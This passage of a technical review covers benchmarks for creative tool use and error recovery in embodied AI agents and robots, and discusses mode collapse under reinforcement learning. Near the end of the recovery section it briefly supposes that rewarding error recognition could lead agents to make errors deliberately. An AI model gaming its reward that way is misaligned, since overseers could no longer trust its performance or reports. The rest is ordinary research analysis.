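| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 2.74 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.48 | 7.0% |
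| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.72 | 9.2% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that strong general models don't necessarily excel at creative tool use, because Qwen3-32B beats GPT-5.2 on the main score. But GPT-5.2 is ahead in the combined column. It picks the expected part less often than Qwen3-32B, but when it does, it usually explains how to use the part. If an improvised solution has to work, GPT-5.2 did better here. The judge may have favored GPT-5.2, though, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the reference solutions.

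Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. Qwen3's main score rose by 6 percentage points from 4 to 14 billion parameters and by only 1 point from 14 to 32 billion. The GPT-5 models show the same flattening.

Qian and colleagues also report little benefit from making models reason step by step through the task, the attributes and the possible uses in a fixed order. Qwen3-32B went from 25.9% to 26.1% and GPT-5 Mini from 16.9% to 16.2%. Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B each gained almost 4 points, which is too much to be chance with this many problems. But the ordinary prompt already tells models to give their reasoning before they answer, so the experiment shows only that a fixed structure adds little for most models, not that reasoning doesn't help.

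Making the models' output more random didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, but smaller models tended to name objects and parts that weren't in the room. Their answers became more varied without producing more solutions, as with the random pile of blocks.

Models did worse when the required use was rare or a last resort, and when there were more distractors. Distractors with a similar use made problems easier, perhaps because a model that sees several sharp objects in one room can guess that the answer involves cutting.

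### Wrong answers that might work

Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the problems. They chose the right object 45.0% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 14.6% of the time, a lower rate than most of the models achieved. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the format, since a scene with 13 objects comes with about 1,400 attributes to read, and people don't improvise tools that way at home. The format is surely part of the reason, but some of the answers marked wrong may also have been good solutions.

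The judge's marks support this suspicion. It rated how feasible each proposed action was, regardless of the reference solution. When GPT-5.2 had the right object and part, its actions averaged 4.39 out of 5. When it had both wrong, which happened in 48% of all problems, they averaged 4.30. GPT-5 Mini's actions averaged 4.26 when it was right and 4.46 when it was wrong. For these two models, the main score hardly separates feasible ideas from infeasible ones. It works better for weaker models such as Qwen3-32B, whose average feasibility mark was 3.23 when it was right and 2.69 when it was wrong.

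Qian and colleagues point out that the judge preferred the reference solution to the model's wrong answer more than 95% of the time. But the judge's verdict wasn't independent, because it also received GPT-5.2's earlier written argument for the reference solution. The people who tried the problems read the justifications too, and rated the persuasiveness of the reference solutions at 3.58 out of 5 on average, which is decent for a good solution but low for the only one counted as correct.

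Using this as a test of creativity also has a more basic problem. GPT-5.2 chooses the best solution based on accessibility, safety, people's willingness and how common the use is, so the correct answer is the most conventional option left in the room. An answer that works but is stranger than the reference counts as a mistake. Problems also come from all six levels of use in roughly equal numbers, so about one in six should have a part's normal use as its answer. A high score would show that a model can find a sensible substitute, which is useful, but not that it can find an original one.

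### Looking for a tool instead of reading about it

An embodied agent doesn't get a written inventory of every object's parts. Qian and colleagues tested models in a more similar situation with an interactive version, in which the model has to request each object's description. Every model did worse in this version. On a sample of about 1,400 problems, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 7.0%.

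Most models stopped looking early. Qwen3-32B took 2.4 turns on average, and it had looked at the right object in only 10% of the problems where it got both the object and the part wrong. But looking more wasn't enough. Llama-3-70B took 7.9 turns and had looked at the right object in 68% of the problems where it got both wrong, yet it scored only 4.7%. In 70% of the problems GPT-5.2 got fully right, it never looked at the right object, so it must have inferred the answer from names and other clues. A test of physical insight should try to prevent this.

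A follow-up, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), replaced most of the text with pictures. Its benchmark, MM-CreativityBench, has 333 test problems. The model first sees a generated image of the whole scene. It can then inspect an object to get a picture and a list of parts, or inspect a part to get a close-up. It finishes by naming an object and a part and describing how to use it. Some distractors look suitable but lack the one attribute that matters, such as a sharp edge, so the model has to look closely.

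No model reached 25%, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open Qwen models. With 333 problems, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so small differences in rank mean little. Qian and colleagues found that models often fixated on a conspicuous object, overlooked the decisive part or described attributes that weren't in the picture. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on examples of careful inspection and on pairs of good and bad attempts, with the bad ones containing invented attributes or premature answers. In the best case, this more than doubled the score. The training problems came from the same knowledge base as the test, so the gain may be smaller on problems from other sources.

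*EscapeBench* (2024) adds a long sequence of actions by putting language model agents in text games modelled on escape rooms. The agent has to get out, but it can't foresee the steps and must discover unusual uses for the objects it finds, such as prying something open with a stick. This is closer to long-horizon play than a single question is, because an agent may need a tool long after first seeing it. An agent that fails to escape may have lacked an idea, forgotten an object or never entered the right room, so the number of escapes alone doesn't measure creativity. *VisEscape* (2025) uses virtual rooms that the agent must explore by sight. Qian and colleagues class it as a test of exploration and decisions, and don't credit it with testing creative tool use.

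Robots have improvised with real objects, but mostly in demonstrations of a method. With RoboTool, an early system built on language models, a four-legged robot that could step only 0.1 metres crossed a 0.4-metre gap between two sofas by pushing a surfboard across it as a bridge. *GROW²* is a newer method for problems such as cutting a cake with a plate when there is no knife. A vision-language model picks the object and the relevant part, and a geometric step finds the exact region to use. This division would suit a benchmark, because a tester could score the choice of plate, the choice of its edge and the cut separately. The scores would then show when a robot had the right idea but lacked the skill to carry it out, for example if it chose the edge but crushed the cake.

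### How this compares with MCU

MCU's score for creative attempts doesn't measure what the agent could have done or whether its attempt was useful. The other two benchmarks measure some of this, mostly by dropping the requirement that the agent be embodied.

| | MCU | MineAnyBuild | CreativityBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the usual solution available? | Usually | Yes | Usually not |
| Does the prompt encourage creativity? | No | Yes | Yes |
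| Who decides what is original? | A model, from video frames | A model, from a picture | Nobody, beyond the choice of objects |
| Must the result work? | No | The blueprint must be usable | Only on paper |
| Does the agent act through a body? | Yes | No | No |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.24 out of 10 and STEVE-1's 6.4% on MCU are hard to compare because only Claude was asked to be creative. The scales also have different minimums, 1 out of 10 for a finished building and zero for MCU.

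Neither benchmark can replace MCU's score. A model that can't pick up the glasses could still pass CreativityBench by naming the lens, and an agent with excellent control could fail it because it can't read.

### A score for improvised solutions

A better score would count only attempts in which an inventive solution was possible, require the result to work, and measure how far it was from what people usually do. Over $N$ attempts with such an opportunity,

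$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, d_i,$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the result works and 0 if it doesn't, and $d_i$ is the distance from the usual solution. To measure the distance, the tester has people do the same task with the same inventory and sorts their successful attempts by method. If $n_m$ people used method $m$ and $n_{\max}$ used the most popular one, then

$$d_m = 1 - \frac{n_m}{n_{\max}}.$$

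The most popular method gets 0, and a method that nobody used gets 1.

One example is MCU's zombie task with the instruction to use a boat removed. The agent must keep the zombie within a marked area for one minute without killing it. Its inventory contains a shovel, some dirt, a boat, and a minecart with rails. The attempt counts as an opportunity only if a tester has first shown that at least two methods work from this starting point. The instruction and any example video must not reveal a method. VPT can't be tested this way because it can't receive the task, and GROOT would need a video that shows only the result.

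Suppose 50 people succeed, in the following ways (all numbers in this example are invented).

| Method | People | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dig a pit | 30 | 0 |
| Build a wall around the zombie | 15 | 0.50 |
| Trap it in a boat | 4 | 0.87 |
| Trap it in a minecart | 1 | 0.97 |

An agent now makes 20 attempts. It digs a pit in 12 of them, and 10 of the pits hold the zombie. It uses the boat in 4, and 3 of those work. In the last 4 it wanders about and does nothing that resembles a method. Its score is

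$$S = \frac{10 \times 0 + 3 \times 0.87}{20} = 13\%.$$

If the tester dropped the requirement that the result works, each aimless attempt would count as fully original and the score would be 37%. Dropping the distance instead would make the score equal to the success rate, 65%, and most of it would come from pits. For comparison, people average 24%.

A script can check $w_i$ from the zombie's position and recognise most methods from the blocks and items in the game's logs. People would only need to classify the unfamiliar cases as a pit, a wall or something else, which is simpler than judging how creative a recording is. They should sort by how the trap works, since otherwise a square pit and a round one would count as different ideas.

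The tester should then repeat the task with the usual methods blocked, for example on a bedrock floor, which players can't dig, and with no dirt in the inventory. The distances stay the same, because they describe what people do when they have a free choice. An agent that traps the zombie only in the blocked version can improvise but prefers the usual methods when they are available. An agent that fails in both versions may not know that boats can hold zombies, or may be unable to steer a boat, so the tester should also run MCU's original task, in which the instruction names the boat.

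The distances depend on who the players are, and with 50 players a single unusual one can create a new category. The method also suits solutions better than products. For a house, the tester could replace $w_i$ with a few practical checks (a roof, a door and room to stand) and have judges compare it with other players' houses to get $d_i$. The score would then depend on the judges' taste again, but only for houses that someone could use.

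## Why agents miss or fail to repair their errors

An explanation for poor recovery is more credible if removing the supposed cause improves recovery. Researchers have tested explanations this way on robot policies, planners and language model agents, by changing what the models learn from, what the training rewards, how often the models observe the scene, and what they can sense or remember. None of these experiments used the agents that MCU tested.

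### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a $T$-step task, as long as it stays in situations the demonstrations cover. If it returned to those situations immediately after every mistake, it would make $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average.

But a mistake can take the agent somewhere no demonstrator went. It has nothing to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, so a first mistake at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ steps. The chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up over all steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

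$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. In 2010, the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this. If each step costs at most 1, a cloned policy's extra cost compared with the demonstrator's is at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

A Minecraft agent that acts on every frame takes 20 steps a second. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps if the agent has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step.

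| After a mistake, the agent | 5 seconds (100 steps) | 50 seconds (1,000 steps) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gets back on course at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gets back on course after a second | 2 | 19 |
| Never gets back on course | 5 | 368 |

On a long task, an agent that recovers slowly takes far fewer wrong steps than one that can't recover. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 10 if the agent can recover, even slowly, and by about 75 if it can't. For the longer task without recovery, the formula gives a higher limit of about 500 wrong steps because it ignores the chance that the agent has already gone wrong.

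This is a worst case, and many real mistakes are harmless. An agent that puts one flower in the wrong place can keep decorating. The argument also doesn't explain why an agent fails to recover from a mistake.

One likely reason is that demonstrations usually show people succeeding, so they rarely show how to recover from an error such as dropping a bowl. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2026) describes a less obvious problem, which is that the arm's position in successful demonstrations matches the stage of the task. For example, when the arm is halfway to the plate, the gripper is always holding the bowl. A policy can therefore learn to judge its progress from the position of its own arm and ignore the object.

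Liu and colleagues saw behaviour that fits this while collecting failures for LIBERO-Recover. In one run, the robot missed a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate. In another, it was supposed to open a drawer but made a placing motion near a plate without first moving the drawer.

### Adding recoveries to the training data

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding examples of error recovery helps, using ERR-VLM, a 2-billion-parameter planner they trained to recover from errors. They first trained it to copy 65,000 examples, some containing corrections. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in the simulator and a reward strengthens the actions that work. In one version, they left the recovery data out of the reinforcement learning.

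| | Copying only | Plus reinforcement learning without recovery data | Plus reinforcement learning with recovery data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on all tasks | 19.0% | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Recovery Rate | 42.5% | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| After manipulation errors | 27.0% | 28.1% | 40.1% |
| After occlusions | 40.7% | 28.7% | 89.2% |
| After missing targets | 59.9% | 60.5% | 67.1% |

Without recovery data, reinforcement learning made the model better at its tasks but no better at recovering. The small fall in the overall Recovery Rate could be due to chance. The fall after occlusions is probably real, since the model repaired 48 of 167, compared with 68 before. Presumably it seldom needed to move its arm out of the way in ordinary runs, so it became less likely to do so.

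Occlusions also account for about three quarters of the gain in the overall rate from recovery data. The repair for an occlusion is a single call to the "home" skill, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn one simple repair very well. The 12-point gain on manipulation errors is smaller but more interesting, because the model has to work out which object to move. The training also carried over to a physical robot, where the full version called "home" after 78.7% of occlusions and the version trained only by copying never did.

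Extra data can help a model whether or not it contains recoveries. To control for this, Xiao and colleagues gave one version of each policy 50 more ordinary demonstrations of parts of the task for each type of error, and gave the other version 50 corrections instead. Over five tasks, the corrections raised the success rate of the robot model π0 from 31.6% to 40.8%, and of π0-FAST from 11.8% to 20.8%. These rates were measured from a normal start, so the benefit was not limited to a special recovery test.

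Zhao and colleagues tried to break the link between the arm's position and the stage of the task. Between two parts of a demonstration, their software moves the arm to a random position, then adds a path back to where the next part begins. The policy trains on the path back but not on the random movement, so it learns to return without learning to move away. It also learns that the arm can be almost anywhere when the next step is to grasp the cup.

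The system also has separate "reset" skills for failures that change the scene, such as a toppled cup. A VLM calls one when it detects that the robot needs it. The whole system builds on the robot model π0.5 and raised average success over nine simulated tasks from 72.2% to 84.0%. On a physical robot, it completed 30 of 40 block-stacking attempts, compared with 25 for π0.5, and 22 of 40 block-insertion attempts, compared with 18. The differences on the physical robot are too small to show much by themselves.

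Most of the gain seems to come from the return paths. On the four simulated tasks for which Zhao and colleagues report the parts separately, π0.5 averaged 60.5% success, the version with return paths 70.0%, and the full system 73.5%. When a person, rather than the VLM, chose the reset skill, success rose to 80.5%, so poor diagnosis limited the system's success. Poor execution also limited it, because some repairs were hard. The robot reset the lid of a coffee machine in 84% of attempts but a fallen coffee pod in only 24%.

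### When recovery training seems not to transfer

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added 3,184 human recoveries to the ordinary LIBERO training data. The recoveries made up 40% of the frames in the mixture. The table gives averages over the four task suites.

| Model | Success after failure, before and after training | Success from a normal start, before and after training |
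|---|---:|---:|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% → 21.2% | 86.5% → 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% → 25.4% | 97.1% → 96.6% |

(With the 20.8% average in the paper's text, OpenVLA-OFT's gain would look almost twice as large.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on saved failures does little for the errors that a policy makes during ordinary runs. But an improvement this small would hardly show up there even if it transferred completely. Suppose that an ordinary run contains at most one serious error, and that GR00T initially recovers from 17.8% of such errors. It fails in 13.5% of ordinary runs, so errors must occur in

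$$\frac{13.5\%}{1-0.178} = 16.4\%$$

of them. If GR00T now recovers from 21.2%, it should fail in $16.4\% \times (1-0.212) = 12.9\%$ of runs and succeed in 87.1%. The measured figure was 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT fails so rarely that the same calculation predicts a gain of only 0.1 points, which random variation could easily hide.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish a transfer problem. The π0 policy that Xiao and colleagues tested failed on two thirds of its tasks before the extra training, so it had much more room to improve.

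It is harder to explain why training on thousands of human recoveries helped so little on the recovery test itself. The training may have been too short, since it made only a single pass over about half of the data mixture. Some repairs also vary from case to case. After a juice container fell over, a model trained on the recoveries still tried to grasp it as if it were upright. When a bowl blocked the way to a wine bottle, the model reached for the bottle anyway and pushed the bowl further out of place. It apparently hadn't learned to clear the way before resuming the task.

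### Learning from its own failures

The compounding argument suggests that a policy should practise in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon turned this idea into a method called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the policy trains on those labels and the original demonstrations.

In *CARE*, policies succeeded more often after training on corrections of failures that resembled their own. Xiao and colleagues created failures by displacing the gripper or the object, drawing the displacements either evenly from a fixed range or from distributions fitted to the policy's own failures. With the same range and number of examples, the fitted distributions raised average success from 44.4% to 56.6% for π0 and from 15.8% to 24.6% for π0-FAST.

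The full CARE system, which also checks for errors while the robot works, raised π0's success rate on four tasks with a physical two-armed robot from 30.8% to 50.0%. FailSafe, the older recovery system, reached 36.3% on the same robot. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

People can also correct a robot while it is learning. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that controls a robot and estimates whether the task is progressing. Within 200 practice attempts, its success rate on four physical tasks rose from about 30% to about 90%. Human help made learning a further 50% more efficient, and the success rate reached as much as 100%.

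The method in *BEE* (2026) predicts both a human's correction and how consistent people would be about each part of it, and keeps the policy close to the human only where people are consistent. For example, people may agree closely on how far to lower a gripper but vary in how they turn it. The method averaged 91.2% success on three physical tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other learning methods with the same amount of practice. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, also uses reinforcement learning to improve robots after their initial training.

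These gains are large, but they don't show how much better the robots became at recovering. A robot that practises a delicate insertion may succeed more often because it misses less often, without getting any better at recovering from a miss. The need for human help fell most with *BEE* on all its physical tasks, but the cause could be either fewer errors or better repairs.

### Rewards that ignore mistakes

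Reinforcement learning can also teach carelessness if the reward counts only progress. For each state $s$, Wang and colleagues calculate

$$q(s) = \text{progress}(s) - \text{penalty}(s),$$

where the penalty counts mistakes such as misplaced objects. Most of the reward for a pick or place action is the change in $q$. If the robot puts a toy on the plate when it belongs in the tray, $q$ falls, and when the robot removes the toy, $q$ rises again. Without the penalty, the wrong placement costs nothing and removing the toy earns nothing, at least until the toy reaches the tray.

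When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, ERR-VLM's task completion rate fell only from 34.1% to 32.0%, but its strict (error-free) success rate fell from 20.9% to 2.8%. The share of completed tasks that were error-free fell from 61% to 9%. Strict success had been higher, at 10.6%, before any reinforcement learning.

The Recovery Rate fell much less, from 65.5% to 57.1%. Rewarding only progress therefore better explains why an agent makes a mess on the way to its goal than why it can't repair an error. Many errors block further progress, so the agent still has a reason to fix those.

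Agents can also learn to repeat errors when training gives a single reward for the whole run. If an agent knocks something over, picks it up and finishes the task, that reward strengthens the mistake as well as the repair. Wang and colleagues tried two methods that judged whole runs, which had Recovery Rates of 47.1% and 49.7%. Their full method, which judges each action and compares it with others of the same type, reached 65.5%.

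### Looking too seldom

A robot that commits to a long action chunk can't react to an error until the chunk ends. The models in LIBERO-Recover normally carry out eight actions, or 0.4 seconds of movement, before getting a new image. Liu and colleagues varied the chunk length from 4 to 32 actions, so the robot moved for 0.2 to 1.6 seconds without a new image. In a 520-step attempt, it got new images 130 times at the shortest setting and 17 times at the longest.

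Recovery declined as the chunks got longer in all four task suites, generally most steeply at the longer end. This makes sense, because in 1.6 seconds a robot can miss an object, lift its empty gripper and start moving toward the target. The exact cause is less certain. Liu and colleagues say they changed only the number of actions carried out, but a model that outputs eight actions can't perform 32 without a new observation, so the longer settings must have involved some other change to the models.

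Short chunks have a drawback too, because they require more decisions in a task, and each decision is another chance to depart from the demonstrations. Designers use chunks partly to reduce the number of decisions. More frequent observation also doesn't guarantee recovery. At the normal setting, the models received new observations more than twice a second and still failed to recover from most errors.

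### Remembering how things were

A single image may not show that anything has gone wrong. A model can't recognize a bowl on its side as a failure without information that the bowl was upright before or should be upright now. Giving the models extra images raised GR00T's recovery from 17.8% to 18.9% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0% to 26.8%. According to the main text by Liu and colleagues, the extra input was the first image of the task, which the model could compare with the current scene.

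The paper's appendix describes the experiment differently. There, the models received the eight previous frames and followed the same training recipe as the models with added human recoveries. If the frames were consecutive, they covered less than half a second, too little to show how the scene originally looked. If the recipe included the human recoveries, the fair comparison is with the models that had those recoveries but no extra images, which scored 21.2% and 25.4%. The images would then have lowered GR00T's recovery score by 2.3 points and raised OpenVLA-OFT's by 1.4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that memory helps, though the idea is reasonable.

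### Sensing that something has failed

A robot can also get direct evidence of a failure through another sense. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a force sensor to tell whether a gripper is holding anything. If the force drops to almost nothing when the gripper should be holding an object, the controller stops the transport and calls a policy trained to retry the grasp.

To train this policy, Peng and colleagues put the simulated arm in a position from early in the transport but left the object on the table. They then had the policy practise grasping and rewarded it if the object stayed attached when the arm lifted it. They also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 22 simulated tasks with a suction gripper.

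| Version | Task success |
|---|---:|
| Original robot policy | 69.2% |
| Full system | 87.6% |
| No special training for retries | 82.4% |
| No check on whether the robot meant to let go | 80.1% |
| No retries after a detected failure | 76.2% |
| No use of force to switch between policies | 74.3% |

The drop to 82.4% shows that the ordinary grasping policy could already retry fairly well once a retry was triggered. Much of the original problem was therefore that the policy didn't act on the failure. The drop to 80.1% shows that false alarms reduce success, because that version misclassified a deliberate release as a lost object and could start an unnecessary retry. On physical tasks, the full system raised the success rates of two robot policies from 26.7% to 51.7% and from 48.3% to 70.0%.

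Force is a convenient signal for a missed grasp, but it wouldn't show that the robot had picked up the wrong object. Xiao and colleagues used cameras and depth estimates to check the positions of the gripper, object and target, which covers more kinds of error. Their monitor made the right decision in 93.8% of cases and took 0.24 seconds. A monitor based on GPT-4.1 was right in 71.4% and took 3.4 seconds, long enough for a moving robot to make the error worse.

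They also measured what happens when a system can detect an error but hasn't practised the repair, and the reverse.

| π0 on five tasks | No added monitoring | Monitoring and corrective instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training examples only | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Corrections in the training data | 40.8% | 54.8% |

Monitoring alone added 4.2 points and training on corrections added 9.2, but together they added 23.2. This is some of the best evidence that poor recovery has more than one cause. Detecting an error helps little if the robot doesn't know what to do next, and a robot that has learned a repair may not use it at the right time.

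### Whether language models catch their own mistakes

Planners often use a language model to judge their own progress, so a general weakness at self-checking would affect them too. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave language models the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else. Its "blind spot" measures how often a model can correct an error in the outside text but leaves it in its own.

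The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models at the time. It also appeared in problems outside mathematics, such as keeping track of objects. Forcing the model to continue with a corrective word such as "wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models evidently could fix many of these errors but didn't start checking. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that training data with few corrections causes the blind spot, which would be the same problem that robots have with perfect demonstrations.

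An agent working through a long task faces a harder test because no one has planted an error for it to find. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, complete tasks by calling software tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later repaired them. The agent made at least one error in 83.7% of runs. It recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and only 14.2% of the runs with errors had all of them corrected.

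In one successful recovery, the agent had to set a spending limit in dollars equal to 20,000 yuan, but entered 20,000. The tool accepted the wrong number without returning an error, so this was a silent error, although the correct figure was already in the agent's history. The agent then noticed in its written reasoning that the converted amount was 2,857.14 and changed the limit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but left recovery rates about the same, much as it did for ERR-VLM without recovery data. Li and Cai therefore looked for points where the agent was looping, or where two attempts at the same task diverged and got different results. They restored the earlier situation, had a stronger model write a hint, and let the agent try again. They removed the hint before training on the new attempt, so that the agent would learn to make the correction unprompted.

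This raised step recovery by 2.49 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, but the trained agent still failed to repair roughly four out of five erroneous steps. Its average task score rose more, from 39.6 to 45.4, probably because it also made fewer errors.

These results should apply at least partly to VLMs that plan, since they are built on language models and write out their reasoning the same way. But prompting them to check for errors will probably help them less than it did in *Self-Correction Bench*. A warning that an error existed helped Hu and colleagues' computer-use agents only a little. In a long task, the agent also has to find the error, undo its effects and finish the work.

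The evidence for VLAs and game policies is only suggestive. They usually write no reasoning, so a tester can't make them write "wait". In RoboRecover, robot policies recovered from their own failures less often than other policies did. This may indicate a blind spot, but the selection of failures exaggerated the difference. A robot may also notice its first failure and fail again because its grasp is poor.

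### What this means for MCU's agents

Experiments with robots and planners give good support for two causes, too few examples of recovery and no reliable signal that something has failed. Long action chunks also seem to hurt. Rewards that ignore mistakes clearly produce careless work, but they affect recovery less. The evidence about memory is too unclear to support a conclusion. For MCU's agents, all of these explanations are at best plausible, and some fit better than others.

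A lack of recovery examples in the training data is a reasonable explanation for why agents fail to repair their errors. VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT all learned from recordings of people playing, which probably lack repairs to mistakes that agents make and people don't, such as mining thin air. The recordings still contain more repairs than typical robot demonstrations, because YouTube players make mistakes on camera and fix them. Training STEVE-1 on corrections to its own mistakes would test this explanation directly. CraftJarvis built MCU on software that already supports reinforcement learning from the judge's scores, though rewarding error recognition could encourage agents to make errors deliberately.

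Rewards can't be the common cause, because only one of the VPT agents had extra training with rewards. Long action chunks are an even less likely explanation, since VPT chooses a new action for every frame and so has a chance to notice an error each time.

The missing signal better fits the failed snow golem, which was a silent error. An agent that copies key presses also has no separate step for comparing the result with a goal. For the VPT agents, a simpler explanation, which needs no experiment, is that they were given no instructions.

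Lack of basic skill probably also contributes. In *FLARE*, the robot often failed to set a fallen coffee pod upright even when that was its only task. An agent that struggles to place a block will also struggle to remove and replace it, which would help explain why MCU's error recognition scores follow task progress so closely. Part of the deficit may also come from recordings that contained no error to repair, and changing an agent's training would not remove that part.

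## Why agents rarely try anything creative

An agent may do nothing inventive because it can't, or because neither its instruction nor its training gives it a reason to. MCU's score would be low either way. No published experiment removes one possible cause and measures that score again, so most of the evidence comes from language models and robots. Much of that evidence concerns variety (doing the same task in different ways), which is easier to achieve than creativity.

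### No reason to try

An agent that has to mine stone can do it fastest with the pickaxe it already holds, and any other method might fail. MCU's agents were also never trained on its creativity score. A low score may therefore show only that they stick to the task.

Language models do become more inventive when asked. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) compares their answers to ordinary prompts with their answers to prompts that ask for creativity. Asking for creativity raised every model's creativity score on open-ended tasks. On tasks with a correct answer, it raised most models' scores but lowered the score of one reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Rewards during training can also help. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), language models rewarded for divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) did better at writing stories, writing code and designing charts.

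No equivalent comparison exists for embodied agents. The nearest evidence is MineAnyBuild, whose prompt asks for imagination. The best model still produced buildings rated below "normal", which suggests that older models, at least, lack the ability to be creative.

### Telling "cannot" from "was not asked"

A tester could give an agent the zombie task with three different instructions. The first says only to trap the zombie, the second also asks for a method that few players would use, and the third names the boat.

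| Plain instruction | Request for an unusual method | Boat named | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digs a pit | Digs a pit | Fails | Lacks the skill |
| Digs a pit | Digs a pit | Succeeds | Lacks the idea |
| Digs a pit | Uses the boat | Succeeds | Had no reason to try |

This works for a planner built on a large language model. The older game policies don't reliably follow such requests, so the tester would have to train a copy of the agent with a bonus for unusual methods that work. If the copy became inventive, the original probably lacked an incentive. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that never finds an unusual method by chance never earns the bonus.

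*RoboWits* (2026) would be a good way to test this with robots. Its simulated tasks for two-armed robots call for creative problem solving, and software scores the results, so the comparison wouldn't depend on a model's creativity ratings.

### How training favours common solutions

Copying people doesn't necessarily make an agent less varied than they are. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 50 players trapped the zombie in a pit and 4 used a boat. An agent that matched them perfectly would use the boat 8% of the time. An agent would not reproduce the boat method if it always chose the most likely action, or if four recordings were too few to learn steering from. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training language models on examples can similarly leave them less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

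Reinforcement learning with a single reward has a stronger tendency to narrow behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses method $m$ with probability $p_m$, and the method succeeds with probability $r_m$. Its average reward is $J = \sum_m p_m r_m$. In the simplest model, the agent has one adjustable preference $\theta_m$ per method, with $p_m$ proportional to $e^{\theta_m}$, and training changes each preference in proportion to

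$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_m} = p_m\,(r_m - J).$$

Suppose the agent digs a pit in 30% of attempts, uses the boat in 4% and wanders about in the rest, and both methods always work. Then $J = 0.34$. The preference for the pit grows at a rate of $0.30 \times 0.66 = 0.198$, and the preference for the boat at $0.04 \times 0.66 = 0.026$. The preference for the pit grows 7.5 times as fast because the agent tries the pit 7.5 times as often. If training continues in small steps until 95% of attempts succeed, the agent digs a pit about 93% of the time and uses the boat about 2% of the time.

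Researchers call this mode collapse. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it in language models that settle on a few high-reward answers and suppress equally valid ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the collapse results from maximising average reward and would persist even with careful tuning.

### How much variety training removes

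The most detailed measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and software measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage of training as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

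| Version | Copying example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning reduced variety only slightly on average, even when it was the only training. The largest loss came when the Think version learned to copy answers from only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety at that stage. But a single reward can have a large effect where one strategy dominates. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the Instruct version's original variety.

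Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, where losing it does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one programming test, 38% of the drop remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% did. The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. The Think and Instruct versions beat the original model in over 97% of story comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

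Two studies looked for the same narrowing in robots. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT with reinforcement learning on LIBERO's object tasks. The model's attempts became steadily more alike, and its success rate levelled off early. When the researchers collected 1,024 attempts per training step and kept only the 512 most varied, the model learned as well as it did from all 1,024, and much better than from 512 attempts not chosen for variety.

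*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed successful attempts separately. As reinforcement learning raised π0's success rate from 41% to 75%, its attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied. The same happened with π0.5. A robot can fail in many ways, so failing less often may make its attempts look more alike even as it gains new ways to succeed. Kong and colleagues did not analyze successful attempts separately, so their robot may not have lost any useful methods.

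Li and colleagues also let π0 try each starting situation up to 256 times. With only a few tries, the version without reinforcement learning found a solution much less often than the version with it, but with many tries it nearly caught up. It could already solve many of these situations, but so rarely that a tester who watched one attempt at each would have concluded that it couldn't.

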